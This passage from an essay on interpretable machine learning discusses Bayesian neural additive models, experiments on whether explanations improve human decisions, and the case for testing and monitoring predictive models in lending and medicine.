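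Their optimism rests partly on networks that compare patches of a new image with patches of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network adds up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers match stored examples. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But they still compute similarity through many hidden layers, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that they can rate patches as similar when people see them as quite different. For open-ended work with text, no model that a person can follow performs nearly as well as a large language model.

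Rudin's policy proposals are more modest than the argument's conclusion. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. I think the reporting rule is better because it doesn't require a regulator to decide whether AUCs of 0.784 and 0.788 are "equal". It would also have given Mbuvha and colleagues a reason to compare their ARD networks with an additive model, which might have done just as well.

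### Additive networks that use ARD

A lender need not choose between neural networks and readable curves, or give up ARD. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, combine all three. Their model gives each input its own small network and adds up the outputs:

$$o = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i;\,\boldsymbol\theta_i), \qquad \boldsymbol\theta_i \sim N(0,\ \alpha_i^{-1} I).$$

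Here $\boldsymbol\theta_i$ contains all the weights of input $i$'s network, which share the precision $\alpha_i$. Bouchiat and colleagues choose these precisions by maximising an approximation to the evidence. Setting its derivative to zero gives MacKay's update again, $\alpha_i = \gamma_i/\lVert\boldsymbol\theta_i\rVert^2$, but the group now includes every weight in the input's network. If $\alpha_i$ becomes very large, the whole curve $f_i$ flattens to zero and the input drops out.

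This avoids the main weakness of the relevance ranking, which misses straight-line effects produced by large output weights. Here the output weights belong to the same group, so they count towards the scale too, unless the analyst gives each layer its own scale. More importantly, the bank doesn't have to use the scale to measure influence, because it can look at the curve for September's payment status and see its direction, its steepness and any sudden jump. A band around each curve shows the model's uncertainty.

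The same curves explain individual decisions. For each patient or applicant, the values $f_i(x_i)$ and the constant add up exactly to the score $o$. Bouchiat and colleagues show one intensive care patient's risk this way, leaving out any contribution whose uncertainty range includes zero. The resulting list is much shorter than the one from an ordinary additive network.

They tested how well the model predicted deaths in intensive care, using data from 14,960 patients in MIMIC-III and 27,347 in another database, HiRID. The table gives the AUC.

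| Model | MIMIC-III | HiRID |
|---|---|---|
| Additive network without ARD | 0.776 | 0.896 |
| Additive network with ARD | 0.796 | 0.901 |
| The same with ten pairs of inputs | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.806 | 0.907 |

The Bayesian version closes most of the gap to boosted trees on MIMIC-III and about half of it on HiRID. The remaining difference of 0.004 on MIMIC-III may be due to chance. The test set had only 2,231 patients, and the published standard errors cover only variation between random seeds.

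Pairs of inputs matter because a sum of one curve per input can't represent both Ana and Ben, for whom a large bill had opposite effects. One could add a joint term for bills and late payment, which a reader could check as a small table. Bouchiat and colleagues find promising pairs by measuring how strongly the output weights of two inputs' networks are correlated in the posterior. Ten pairs are sometimes too few. On a robot-arm dataset, adding ten pairs improved the model's score from −0.20 to −0.28 (lower is better), but boosted trees reached −0.50.

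Correlated inputs also remain a problem. The MIMIC-III model dropped blood bicarbonate entirely because another measurement, the anion gap, carried the same information. A doctor who saw the flat curve might wrongly conclude that bicarbonate has no bearing on survival. The model's calculation is transparent, but it doesn't show which of two overlapping measurements matters in the body.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

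The argument depends on the premise that people make better decisions if they can see a model's reasons. Experiments give this premise little support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight attributes. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions.

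Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-attribute model were better at predicting its output, but they did not make better use of its predictions. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect information overload. This result is a difficulty for Rudin's argument because the model was inherently interpretable and its coefficients were completely faithful.

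Explanations of black boxes have a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Ribeiro, who had argued for explaining black boxes in 2016, was a coauthor.

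Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a study closer to a real high-stakes decision. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The AI's explanations highlighted areas of the X-ray. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

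| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations should have helped clinicians spot the biased model, which relied on irrelevant features such as the patient's age. They reduced the damage by about two points, a change that was not statistically significant, and most of the damage remained.

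Experts in machine learning make these mistakes too. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP and plots from additive models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. So a bank can't assume that its analysts will catch a strange curve just because they can look at it. Chen and Ye did catch one, but they had built the model themselves.

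Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in a series of maze-solving experiments that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that an explanation should make mistakes quick to find. "Your record shows a late payment in April" might do this, because Clara can check her bank statement, but a list of 23 relevance scores would not, because she has nothing to compare it with. None of these experiments tested an ARD ranking, so its effect on lenders' decisions is unknown.

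### The case for testing and monitoring

People who share London's view can use these experiments to support a different safeguard, testing the network as regulators test a drug. The bank would stop changing the network and try it on applicants from later months, comparing predicted and actual default rates overall and within groups. It would then run the network alongside its existing process without acting on the network's results. Next, it could introduce the network in a random half of its branches and compare outcomes with the other half. After launch, it would monitor changes in its applicants and the network's error rates, and withdraw the network if either passed a limit set in advance.

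This approach has the advantage of measuring harm directly. It also works for any model, including foundation models that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't depend on a loan officer noticing a mistake in an explanation. If a more accurate network would spare 1,000 people a wrong refusal, banning it would deny those people loans in order to provide reasons that many applicants never ask for.

Breast cancer screening shows that such testing is possible. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, about 80,000 women were randomly assigned to standard screening or to screening supported by a neural network. Screening with the network detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The trial is much better evidence for using the network than a plausible explanation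 of how it reads an X-ray would be, though finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die.

Testing is harder in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Suppose the network predicts a 44% risk of default for a group whose true rate is 30%. With a cut-off of 40%, nobody in the group gets a loan, so the bank never gets the repayment data that could reveal the error. A readable model wouldn't solve this, because its curves would show that the group gets a high score but not that the score is wrong. The bank could find out by lending to 100 randomly chosen members of the group. It would expect about 30 defaults instead of 44, a difference of about three standard errors. The bank would lose money on those defaults, and the people who defaulted might be worse off too.

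The pneumonia study poses a harder problem for relying on tests alone. A randomised trial of sending home patients predicted to be low-risk could have revealed the error about asthma, but only after some of them had become seriously ill or died. The researchers avoided that harm by reading a simple model first.
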